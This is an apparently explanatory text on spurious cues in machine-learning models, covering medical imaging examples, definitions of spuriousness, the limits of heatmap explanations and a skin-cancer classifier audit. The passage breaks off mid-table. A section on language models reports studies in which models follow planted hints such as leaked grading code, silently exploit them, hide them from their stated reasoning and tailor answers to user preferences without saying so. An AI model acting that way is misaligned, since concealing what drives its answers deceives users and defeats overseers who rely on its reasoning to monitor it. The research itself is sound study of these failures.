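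Kahneman and Klein want people to keep monitoring an algorithm's performance and relevant changes in its environment. They warn that this is difficult because operators tend to become passive and less vigilant when an algorithm makes the decisions.

The second condition depends on whether training included cases where the cue and the target did not match. In the skin-lesion training set described earlier, only benign pictures contained a coloured patch. In any comparison between a benign picture with a patch and a malignant picture, the patch therefore correctly identifies the benign one. W is 0, so the patch has a validity of 1.00 in that dataset, although it has nothing to do with cancer. Only malignant lesions with a patch could have lowered this figure. Even then, a few might not have been enough. If one in a hundred pictures with a patch had been malignant, "patch means benign" would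 still have been right for 99% of them.

Professionals usually learn in the kind of environment where they will work, so it makes sense to ask whether that environment is regular and whether they have had time to learn it. The comparison with models is limited because a model may be trained on one dataset and used somewhere else. The dataset can be extremely regular, with a clear answer for every example, and the model can go through it many times. The watermark classifier met both conditions, taken literally. Because a model can learn regularities that exist only in its training dataset, an overseer also has to ask about the environment where people will use it.

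Consistency is weaker evidence of skill in a model than it was in the auditors, because a fixed model normally gives the same output for the same input. Kahneman and Klein note that statistical methods are better than people at detecting weak cues and applying them every time. This helps when the cues are sound, but it also means that a model can consistently use a faint trace of where an image came from, which a doctor looking at the same image might never notice.

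## What makes a cue spurious if it predicts well?

A collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. On an X-ray, the edge of the lung often appears as a thin line away from the ribs. Doctors insert a tube called a chest drain to let the air out, and the drain shows up on later X-rays. A model trained on hospital X-rays can therefore use either the lung edge or the drain as a cue.

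Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 1,000 patients. These numbers are invented:

| | Drain visible | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| No collapsed lung | 8 | 792 | 800 |
| Total | 168 | 832 | 1,000 |

The rule "drain means collapsed lung" correctly classifies 952 of the 1,000 patients, an accuracy of 95.2%, and its AUROC is about 0.90. The drain's cue validity is above 0.99 because, if we pair every sick patient with every healthy one, the drain points to the sick patient in 126,720 pairs and to the healthy one in 320.

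Yet the rule misses all 40 untreated patients, who need a doctor most. Accuracy would not reveal this even on only the X-rays without a drain, because the rule would label all 832 of those patients healthy and be right about 792 of them, which is again 95.2%.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a milder version of this problem in a real model trained on CXR14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. The radiologist then found drains in 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set. The model's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Untreated cases are life-threatening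 and treated ones usually are not, so the overall figure overstated the model's performance on the patients at greatest risk.

An AUROC of 0.77 is still well above guessing, so this model must have used other cues too. The drain may not explain the whole gap, because the X-rays with drains also had more reliable labels, and doctors may be more likely to drain a large collapse, which is easier to see.

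*Beyond Metadata* (2026) reports that traces of medical care remain a problem for newer systems. The chest drain has become a standard example, and *ShortKit-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to illustrate shortcuts, defined as signals that are non-causal, irrelevant to the task, and predictive in training but unstable when conditions change. But a cue can have some of these properties without the others.

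*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) identifies four kinds of complaint that researchers make when they call a correlation "spurious". In one example, a pneumonia model relied on the metal tokens technicians place on patients before an X-ray. Someone could object that the token is irrelevant to pneumonia, that the model will fail at other hospitals, that a doctor would not decide this way, or that the mistakes could harm patients. Very few of the papers in the first round of the survey used a formal causal definition. Other researchers have proposed more exact definitions, but these differ on whether the chest drain counts as spurious.

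### Cues that stop working

One approach is to call a cue spurious if it helps in training but not in use. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state this formally. They split the model's input into a core part and a spurious part, and require that:

- in training, P(target | core, spurious) ≠ P(target | core)
- in use, P(target | core, spurious) = P(target | core)

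During training, the spurious part adds information about the target beyond what the core part provides, but it adds none once people use the model.

Their own example comes from optimisation, where an algorithm searches for the input that gives the lowest value. Some of these algorithms only check which of two values is lower and ignore the size of the difference. Rescaling the values, even unevenly, therefore doesn't affect the search as long as their order stays the same. Tanaka and colleagues trained a model to predict how often one such algorithm would beat another. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

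The model scored 0.85 on the original test problems and 0.23 on stretched versions of them, even though the right answers were the same. A model that used only features unaffected by stretching scored 0.45 on both. Much of the first model's success came from information that the algorithms don't use. The example is unusually clear because the researchers knew exactly which information could matter.

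Whether the chest drain counts as spurious depends on where the hospital uses the model. In an emergency department that X-rays patients before treating them, nobody has a drain yet, so the drain adds no information and is spurious. If the hospital instead ran the model on every X-ray it takes, with the same mix of patients as in the table, the drain would stay as informative as it was in training. It would not count as spurious then, even though the rule would still miss all 40 untreated patients.

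The definition also excludes some obvious shortcuts. The outline of a horse is enough to tell whether a photograph shows a horse, so the copyright watermark added no further information, even in training. Under a strict reading, the watermark would not be spurious, even though the older classifier relied on it.

### Cues that should not change the answer

Another approach is to change the cue and see whether the model's answer changes when it shouldn't. For example, a tool that judges whether a restaurant review is positive should give the same answer if "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turn this idea into a definition. Let Z be something that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had had the value z, with everything else the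 same. A model f is *counterfactually invariant* to Z if, for any two values z and z′:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

Let Z be whether a drain is visible. If someone edits a drain into the X-ray of a healthy patient, the rule's answer switches from "healthy" to "collapsed lung", so the rule fails the test. It fails wherever the hospital plans to use it, including on the full mix of patients. The watermark classifier also fails, since pasting the watermark onto a picture of a sports car made it answer "horse". The edit has to leave the rest of the picture unchanged, because a real drain would also let a collapsed lung expand again, which could change the right answer.

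Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, invariance helps a model transfer to new places. One version of their theorem covers cases where the target causes the input, as a disease affects an X-ray. It assumes that the causal relations and the frequency of the target are the same in training and in the new place, and that only the non-causal link between the cue, Z, and the target differs. The best invariant model in training is then also the best invariant model in the new place. A model that uses the cue could still perform better wherever the cue predicts well.

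However, someone has to choose Z. If an overseer chose the lung edge as Z, a good model would fail, because its answer ought to change when the lung edge does. Veitch and colleagues accept that this choice is a judgement about the particular use. Using a film's genre to help guess a reviewer's opinion, for instance, may be reasonable in one application but not in another.

### Cues that are necessary but not sufficient

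Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, argue that researchers use "spurious" for two different kinds of cue. They separate them with two probabilities:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the right label would change if we took the cue out of an example that has both the cue and the label.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the label would become right if we added the cue to an example that has neither.

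In film reviews, the name "Spielberg" scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because swapping in another director doesn't change what the reviewer thought. When the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, the word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient. If the second sentence is "The differential will not grow", removing "not" may remove the contradiction, but plenty of sentences contain "not" without contradicting anything.

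Joshi and colleagues define a cue's spuriousness as 1 minus its probability of sufficiency, so "Spielberg" and "not" both count as spurious. A model should ignore "Spielberg", but it should use "not" together with the rest of the sentence. With a cue like "not", the mistake is relying on it alone. An overseer who finds that a model depends on one cue therefore needs to know whether that cue is enough to determine the answer.

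The two kinds also need different tests. To check for reliance on "Spielberg", one can change the name and see whether the answer changes. Removing "not" often should change the answer, so one has to keep the word and vary the words around it, which brings in new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues ran two such tests for another cue of this kind, the number of words that two sentences share. Both tests used pairs of sentences that shared most of their words, although the second sentence did not follow from the first. The same model got 93.6% right in one test and 56.2% in the other, which contained constructions rare in its training data.

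The chest drain is like "Spielberg" because editing it into or out of an X-ray doesn't change the right label, which is whether the patient's lung has collapsed. But the same is true of the lung edge, since drawing one on a healthy patient's X-ray doesn't make the patient ill. In language tasks, changing the words can change the right label because the label is usually what a competent reader would say. In medicine, the right label is a fact about the patient, which no edit to the picture can change. If we redefine the label as what a radiologist would say about the picture, the lung edge becomes close to sufficient, but the model is then predicting radiologists' opinions.

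Joshi and colleagues admit that their definition may be too strict even for language, because context can change the effect of almost any word. They suggest treating a cue as sound in practice if its probability of sufficiency is high.

### Is every single cue spurious?

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue that in tasks that require understanding language, every correlation between a single simple feature, such as a word, and the label is spurious. "Amazing" often appears in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence, and would not judge a review by that word alone. In an ideal test of understanding with two labels, each word would therefore appear equally often with both.

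Their model of how real datasets depart from this ideal is simple. Someone collects reviews from a balanced source, but throws out a negative review containing "amazing" with probability r and draws another. Among the reviews with "amazing" that remain, the share of positive ones is:

P(positive | "amazing") = 1 / (2 − r)

If r is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. In 100 such reviews, nobody could tell this from chance. In 10,000, the share would be more than five standard errors from 50%. Collecting more data the same way doesn't remove the bias, and it makes smaller biases detectable.

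Models do pick up such biases. Gardner and colleagues found words with a strong statistical link to one answer in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and gave them to a trained model one at a time with no other text. On average, the model gave the linked answer a probability 8 to 15 percentage points higher than it did for weakly linked words.

The chest drain is spurious by this standard, but so is the lung edge, because both correlate with the label. Gardner and colleagues make the claim only about language, and there are objections to it even there.

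In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) considers the sentence "the pizza was amazing" in a dataset where both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews. Gardner and colleagues' standard treats the two words alike, but it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza and hard to imagine any who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the opinion the same, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it.

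A word can also affect the opinion a review expresses without being correlated with it. Suppose half the positive reviews and half the negative ones use a negated verb, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Neither the verb nor the adjective then predicts the opinion by itself, although changing either one reverses it. Eisenstein concludes that "spurious" can't be usefully defined without knowledge of the subject matter.

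Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the argument extends beyond single words. They imagine a model trained on "very good" and "not bad", labelled positive, and "very bad" and "not good", labelled negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the set is balanced. The model could still memorise "very good" as positive and then misread "not very good". Balancing pairs of words would solve this, but the same problem would return with longer phrases. Balancing every combination up to the length of the longest document would leave the model nothing to learn.

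They also think some of these correlations are worth keeping. People rely on defaults when they lack context, for example by assuming that a question about the president means the current one. A default is sometimes wrong, but a reader without defaults would understand much less.

Whether a predictive cue is spurious depends on the model's purpose. Gardner and colleagues say that relying on the word "amazing" helps if the aim is to classify film reviews accurately, and is a distraction only if the aim is to build or test a machine that understands how language expresses opinions.

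### Why a sound cue need not be a cause

Bell and Wang explain that in statistics, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other and the correlation comes from chance or a third factor. This definition is too strict for judging cues. Bell and Wang point out that the phase of the moon affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so the correlation between tides and brightness is spurious in the statistical sense. But the moon affects both reliably, so someone could predict the tides fairly well from the brightness.

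An even stricter requirement is that a cue cause the target. An overseer who applied it would reject most of the signs doctors use, because doctors diagnose largely from the effects of disease. A fever, for example, is an effect of an infection, and the edge of a collapsed lung is an effect of the collapse.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the drain a non-causal feature, but both the drain and the lung edge are effects of the collapse. The lung edge appears because of the air in the chest, while the drain appears because a doctor has already made the diagnosis. Clever Hans relied on the same kind of cue as the drain, a head movement that came at the right moment only if the questioner already knew the answer. An overseer can therefore ask whether the cue would be there if nobody had worked out the answer yet.

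This question doesn't settle every case. A model may reasonably use a nurse's remark that a patient looks unwell, if nurses will keep making such remarks before the model runs. Cues that depend on other people's judgement need extra care, because they can disappear when those people act differently.

### A true pattern that was dangerous to use

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) revisits a mid-1990s project in which researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. On one dataset, the best neural network had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for a simpler statistical model. Another method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

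The rule matched the records because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous without hospital care, so a hospital that followed the rule might have sent home patients who were at high risk.

The asthma rule is harder to fault than the chest drain cue. Asthma is medically relevant, and doctors know about it before they decide on treatment. The link was in a way causal, since asthma led to intensive care, which saved lives. More test data from the same hospitals would have confirmed the rule as long as doctors kept treating asthma patients this way. The rule would have failed only once doctors acted on it, and by then patients might have died.

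The prediction target was wrong. The records showed how often patients died after receiving the usual care, but a doctor deciding whom to admit needs to know how likely a patient is to die without hospital care.

Whether a cue is sound or spurious depends on the decision it is used for. Caruana (2022) noted in a talk that a model with the asthma rule is good for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to predict what will happen to patients under normal care, and the asthma rule is correct for that purpose. The chest drain could also be a sound cue if a hospital wanted to search its archive for patients it had treated for a collapsed lung. In the invented example, searching for chest drains would find all 160 of them, with only eight false alarms.

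The project's researchers could have corrected the neural network's error about asthma, for example by retraining it without asthma patients. They rejected the network because they couldn't tell what else it had learned. It might also have rated pregnant women as low-risk if they too had received more intensive treatment.

For their 2015 paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a model that people can inspect and edit. It has a separate score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, adds up a patient's scores, and turns the total into a probability of death:

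probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

A total of −2.2 gives a risk of about 10%. If asthma had a score of −0.3 (an invented figure), it would lower that patient's risk to 7.6%. If a doctor changed the score to +0.3, the risk would be 13%. The new model had also learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma, and Caruana and colleagues suggest changing this score to zero or a positive value. The right value has to come from medical knowledge, because the records probably include few asthma patients whom doctors treated at home.

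The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues again suspect the cause is earlier and more aggressive care, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the scores. Both patterns look odd, like the asthma rule, but that doesn't make them wrong. Some of the signs nurses used to detect infection in newborns also looked odd but were right.

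### The part that no test can settle

If soundness depends on the purpose, data alone cannot determine it. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) designed their audit in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* with this limit in mind. They studied how well models predict human preferences, such as which jokes get upvotes and which papers win prizes, and how much of those preferences people can put into words. A model that learned, for example, the time of day when popular jokes appeared would have distorted their results. They therefore call a feature spurious if it predicts the label because of the text's context or how it was collected or selected, rather than because of the work's quality.

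The audit has three main parts:

1. *Channel tests* check what a feature actually measures. In one of them, the researchers shuffle the words of each text. A feature that supposedly measures a joke's surprise ending should stop predicting upvotes, because shuffling destroys the ending. If it still predicts them, it is probably measuring something like length or vocabulary.
2. *Path tests* check whether a feature predicts only because of a known suspect. The researchers compare texts that are alike in the suspect respect, for example jokes from the same period. If the feature no longer predicts anything within these groups, its success came from the suspect.
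3. In the *adjudication*, a language model reads the evidence and decides whether the feature measures the quality of the work or something incidental. A second model settles disagreements.

The researchers also redid the data collection where possible. They had sketches from the television show *Saturday Night Live*, some broadcast and some cut after rehearsal. Fans had transcribed the broadcast sketches and software had transcribed the others, so a classifier could partly tell the two apart by transcription style, with an AUROC of 0.73. When the same software transcribed both, the AUROC fell to 0.55.

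Spangher and colleagues treat spuriousness as partly a testable question and partly a normative one. Tests can show that a feature's success comes entirely from, say, text length, but not whether length should count. Readers may really prefer longer stories, or the researchers' sampling may have made length predictive, and someone has to decide what "quality" includes.

To check the audit, they added a footnote mark to 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the unpopular ones. They wrote two features that detected the mark, and disguised one as a judgement of style, "typographic closure after the punchline". The disguised feature had an AUROC of 0.70 overall, but 0.50 among jokes with the mark and among jokes without it. The audit identified both planted features as spurious, and its statistical tests flagged none of 112 features that measured quality. The shuffling test failed to catch the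 planted features because shuffling moved the mark away from the end of the joke, so both features stopped predicting popularity, just as a real measure of quality would.

The statistical tests did much worse on features that nobody had planted. They flagged only six of the 68 that the researchers classed as spurious, and the other 62 depended on adjudication, which relies on judgement. Three of the audit's 14 planned checks had not yet been run and might catch more.

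Some of those judgements are debatable. The audit treated unidiomatic English with grammatical slips as a spurious feature for predicting which papers a conference accepts. Someone who wants to predict a paper's scientific merit would agree, but an editor might reply that clear writing is part of a good paper. More data on which papers reviewers accepted would not resolve this, because both sides can agree that reviewers respond to grammar and still disagree about whether they should.

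## Does the explanation show the cue the model really uses?

Caruana and colleagues could find the asthma rule by reading their model's scores, but a deep neural network has no such scores. Its overseer usually gets written reasoning or a heatmap, which *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026) describes as only an approximation of what influenced the prediction.

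An explanation can leave out a cue that the model uses, so the overseer may approve the model without knowing what it depends on. It can also show a cue that the model doesn't use, which may lead the overseer to reject a good model.

### Searching for a planted cue

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) looked for both errors by training models on cues they had planted. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of dog breeds. They added a hospital's text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag marked the pre-puberty group.

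To confirm that a model had learned the tag, they added it to X-rays that the model had placed in another group, and counted how often the answer changed:

spurious score = P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag | answer was something else without it)

They called a model "spurious" if this score was above 0.85 for one of the artefacts, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for all of them. They then tried three kinds of explanation:

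- *Heatmaps*, made by four different methods.
- *Concept scores*, which measure how strongly an output responds to a concept that the user defines with example images, such as the wrist or a finger joint.
- *Training-example rankings*, which list the training images that most influenced an output.

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the X-ray contained one. On a scale where 1 means identical, the spurious hand model's heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal heatmap that highlighted only the tag. The normal model ignored the tag, but its heatmaps still scored between 0.46 and 0.61. Results for the stripes were similar. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur, even though the researchers knew it was there. On images without the artefact, the heatmaps did not clearly show that anything was wrong.

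Concept scores raised fewer false alarms. They detected the tag and the stripes only if someone thought to test for them, and they also did poorly on the blur. When the researchers tested only anatomical concepts, the spurious and normal models looked alike. Training-example rankings had the same weakness, because the user had to start from an image that contained the artefact.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. The answers ran from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned some participants about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. These are the median answers:

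| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example rankings | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the spurious model. Heatmaps seem to have made people a little less confident in it, but a median of 3 would probably not stop a hospital or company from using a model.

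Explanations can still be useful despite this result. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way of scoring them and argued that some may detect artefacts the user doesn't know about. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that audits based on explanations have repeatedly found unexpected faults in accurate models. An overseer can reasonably use a heatmap to decide what to test next, but a heatmap that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence.

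### Heatmaps that highlight whatever stands out

More recent work suggests that the false alarms are worse than they seemed. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, so the watermark was a useful cue. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had one, so it predicted nothing. The third version had no watermarks.

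All five heatmap methods highlighted the watermark in test images, whichever version the network had learned from. The presence of a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the heatmaps highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been a useful cue in training explained at most 3%. A simple edge-detection filter, which has no access to the network, produced similar pictures. *RoentMod* (2025) cites studies in which heatmaps stayed nearly identical after researchers replaced a model's learned settings with random ones.

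Clark and colleagues mention that the heatmaps could be right to highlight a watermark that predicts nothing, because it can still cover part of the animal and a good model may use it to work out what lies underneath. This can't explain why the heatmaps also highlighted watermarks for networks that had never seen one in training.

Lapuschkin and colleagues had used one of the five methods, with the same settings, on the horse pictures. The cutting and pasting, rather than the heatmap, established that the older classifier depended on the watermark, since the heatmap might have looked much the same if the classifier had ignored it.

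### The right place but the wrong property

CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* describes a model that detects brain tumours in scans. In one scan, the highlighted area matches the tumour well. In another, the model again gives the right answer, but the highlighted area is the patient's eyeball. The second scan is an obvious warning, but the first may be too reassuring. Its highlighting shows only that something in the area of the tumour mattered, which could be the tumour's shape, its brightness or a texture produced by one type of scanner.

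A chest drain can cross the part of an X-ray where the edge of a collapsed lung is visible. If the explanation highlights that area, the model may have learned either the lung edge or the drain. Other cues, such as the overall colour of a skin photograph, belong to the whole image and have no location to highlight. One dermatology experiment tested the effect of colour by shifting it. Some cues are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) cites research in which models predicted patients' race from medical images although human experts could not see any sign of it.

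### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Unlike a heatmap, written reasoning can name a property explicitly. To test whether the model really used the property it names, researchers plant a hint in a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A, or grading code that reveals the expected letter. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably influenced it, and the reasoning should mention this.

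The newest results of this kind come from *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a post from the research organisation Redwood Research. It covers thirty models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and reports that all of them still followed some incorrect hints. Anthropic had written that its recent models no longer followed such hints often enough for the test to be useful. The GPT-5.6 models were among those that followed incorrect hints most, and they rarely mentioned the hints. For these and many of the other newest models, only a summary of the reasoning was available, and the summaries may have left out some mentions of the hints.

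All thirty models mentioned hints more often when the hints led them to a wrong answer than when they led them to the right one. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it fell to 19 when the researchers left out questions that a model sometimes got right without the hint. This is a problem for an overseer because shortcuts usually give the right answer on data like the training data, so they may be the cues that models are least likely to mention.

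Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 openly available models with a subtler cue, the user's preferences. In one scenario, about a county vote on resettling refugees, the model could learn the user's politics either from the message or from a file returned by a software tool. Answers followed the user's preference in roughly half of the cases that counted. Every model was less likely to say it was tailoring its answer when the preference came from a tool. The same was true when it had to infer the preference from raw material such as emails. The difference in how often models disclosed the tailoring, between message and tool, ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning affected them differently and did not reliably make them as open about preferences from a tool as about those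 in the message.

Such tests began with a 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how they added to prompts either suggested answers or example questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern. The models' answers shifted to match, but their reasoning did not mention these influences.

Chen and colleagues' *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) introduced the six kinds of hint that the Redwood researchers later reused. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length before answering. Both switched to the hinted option significantly more often than to the other options. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. In another experiment,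 further training made models exploit hints more, but they acknowledged doing so less than 2% of the time.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence 59% of the time, while Young, who used more explicit hints, found 75%. Another language model has to judge whether each piece of reasoning acknowledges the hint, and two ways of judging the same cases gave averages of 70% and 83% across Young's 12 models.

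An example from the Redwood post shows why judges disagree. DeepSeek-R1 answered a question about an 87-year-old patient who was refusing insulin, and leaked grading code pointed to the wrong answer, a court-appointed guardian. In its private reasoning, the model repeatedly noted the code's answer but concluded that doctors should respect the refusal. In its visible response, it then chose the guardian, citing the patient's age and isolation without mentioning the code. Both judges agreed that the reasoning mentioned the code, but only one thought that the answer depended on it. An overseer who saw only the response would have found a respectable medical argument. Similarly, Young's keyword search found that about 88% of private reasoning mentioned the hint, but only about 29% of final answers did.

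Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. They generated many answers to the same question. With the professor hint, one small model mentioned it at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. Two others stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly raised the rate when the hint was in a data field or a visual mark. They are right that incomplete reasoning can still be accurate in what it includes, but an overseer needs to know about the missing cue. Reading several samples is an easy way to look for it.

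Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard tests that contained no planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends continuing to use written reasoning to monitor models, but checking it by other means before treating it as an explanation.

### Change the cue, then remove it

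*From Explainable to Explained AI* (2025) objects that people often call a heatmap "the explanation" even though the field lacks good methods for proving an explanation wrong. A displayed cue should pass two basic tests before anyone debates whether it is sound.

The first test is to change the cue, leave everything else alone, and see whether the output changes. Adebayo and colleagues' spurious score is one such test. For written reasoning, *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' statements match their behaviour, describes changing the factors given as decisive in the reasoning. If a model writes that a patient's age settled the diagnosis, the tester changes the age and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies.

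If the output changes, the model uses the cue in cases like those tested. This doesn't show that the model uses only that cue, or that the cue is bad, since a good model would also respond to the lung edge.

The second test is to remove the cue from the test data, or make it uninformative, and see whether performance falls. Clark and colleagues' cats and dogs provide an example, with results in AUROC:

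| Watermarks in training | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| On half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The watermark accounted for part of the 0.92 scored by the networks in the first row. Without it they still scored 0.86, so they had also learned something about the animals. They did worse when half the cats and half the dogs had a watermark, because the watermark was then a misleading cue for many pictures.

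The networks in the bottom row were trained on images without watermarks, so they can't have learned to rely on them, but their score still fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when watermarks appeared at random. A small fall after an edit may therefore only mean that the edited images differ from the ones the model was trained on. A sensible control is to edit something irrelevant by a similar amount and compare the two falls.

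The two tests can disagree:

| Output when the cue changes | Performance when the cue is gone | What an overseer may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | Falls | The model uses the cue, and some of its measured success probably depends on it |
| Moves | Holds | The model uses the cue, but other cues can replace it or it adds little in this test data |
| Stays | Falls | The removal may have damaged something else, or the change may have been too small |
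| Stays | Holds | There is no sign that the model uses the cue in these cases |

### When one cue hides another

The last row of that table is easy to misread because, when two cues usually occur together, either one can be enough to produce the answer. Suppose a model uses only two cues in an X-ray, giving 6 points for a visible lung edge and 6 for a chest drain, and answers "collapsed lung" at 5 points or more. A treated patient's X-ray that shows both cues gets 12 points. Erasing either one leaves 6 points, so the answer stays the same. Each test therefore suggests that the model ignores the erased cue, even though it uses both.

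Erasing both would reveal this, because the score would drop to 0. Adding a drain to a healthy patient's X-ray would also reveal it, because the score would rise from 0 to 6 and the answer would change. An overseer should therefore test a suspected cue in cases where the cues that usually appear with it are missing, and also remove them all together. Recording the model's score as well as its answer helps, because the score fell from 12 to 6 when the drain was erased. If the model reports only a probability, this change may be hard to see, because a fall from 99.9% to 99% looks negligible.

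## How well do doctors judge the cues that medical AI uses?

Once a test has shown that a model uses a cue, someone has to decide whether the model should rely on it. For medical AI, doctors are the obvious choice, and researchers have asked them to judge cues in two settings. In an audit, a few specialists study a model over many images with no patient waiting. In ordinary use, a doctor sees one AI answer, perhaps with an explanation, and has to make a diagnosis. Doctors seem to judge cues much better in audits, though nobody has scored the two settings in the same way.

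### An audit of five skin-cancer classifiers

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a May 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, audited five models that classify pictures of skin lesions. Two were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD). DeepDerm was a reproduction of an academic classifier famous for "dermatologist-level" performance. ModelDerm was another academic classifier, and a later version of it is approved for use in Europe. The fifth, SIIM-ISIC, was a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 melanoma competition. The study later appeared in Nature Biomedical Engineering, but the numbers below come from the preprint.

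The classifiers had to tell melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Some of the pictures were dermoscopic, which means that they came from a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The others were clinical photographs from ordinary cameras. The audit had four steps:

1. *Generate.* The researchers trained an image generator for each classifier and each kind of picture, ten in all. From one real picture, a generator made two counterfactual images, one that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Training rewarded the generator for realistic images that got the intended score and stayed close to the original.
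2. *Screen.* A picture stayed in the study only if, for all five classifiers, both versions got the intended verdict and dermatologists saw no distracting flaws in them. This left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical pictures, or 960 pairs across the five classifiers.
3. *Annotate.* Two dermatologists, working independently, said which image in each pair looked more like melanoma and then recorded every difference they noticed. They did not know which classifier a pair came from or which image it had scored as malignant, and the pairs came in random order.
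4. *Count.* For each classifier, the researchers counted how often each difference appeared and in which direction. They assigned a cue a direction only if one direction was at least twice as common as the other.

At first, the dermatologists described the differences in their own words. After each dermatologist had done 100 pairs, the researchers turned these descriptions into a menu, which the dermatologists could still add to. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour.

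DeGrave and colleagues compared two generated images, instead of a generated image with the original, because a generator may leave its own traces on everything it makes, such as a slight loss of detail. If both images have the same trace, nobody will mistake it for something the classifier responded to. They also changed the method because an earlier version could alter features that had no effect on the classifier's output.

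The dermatologists often noted that the skin looked pinker in one image of a pair than in the other. To test whether this affected the AI scores, the researchers digitally shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection. Pinker images got more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant scores from Scanoma, as the pairs had suggested. The largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1.

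This check was possible only because software can change colour precisely. There was no reliable way to add, say, an irregular pigment pattern to a lesion without altering something else. The evidence for the other cues therefore depends on the generators and on what the dermatologists could see.

### Three groups of cues

The cues fall roughly into three groups:

| Group | Cue | Effect on the classifiers |
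|---|---|---|
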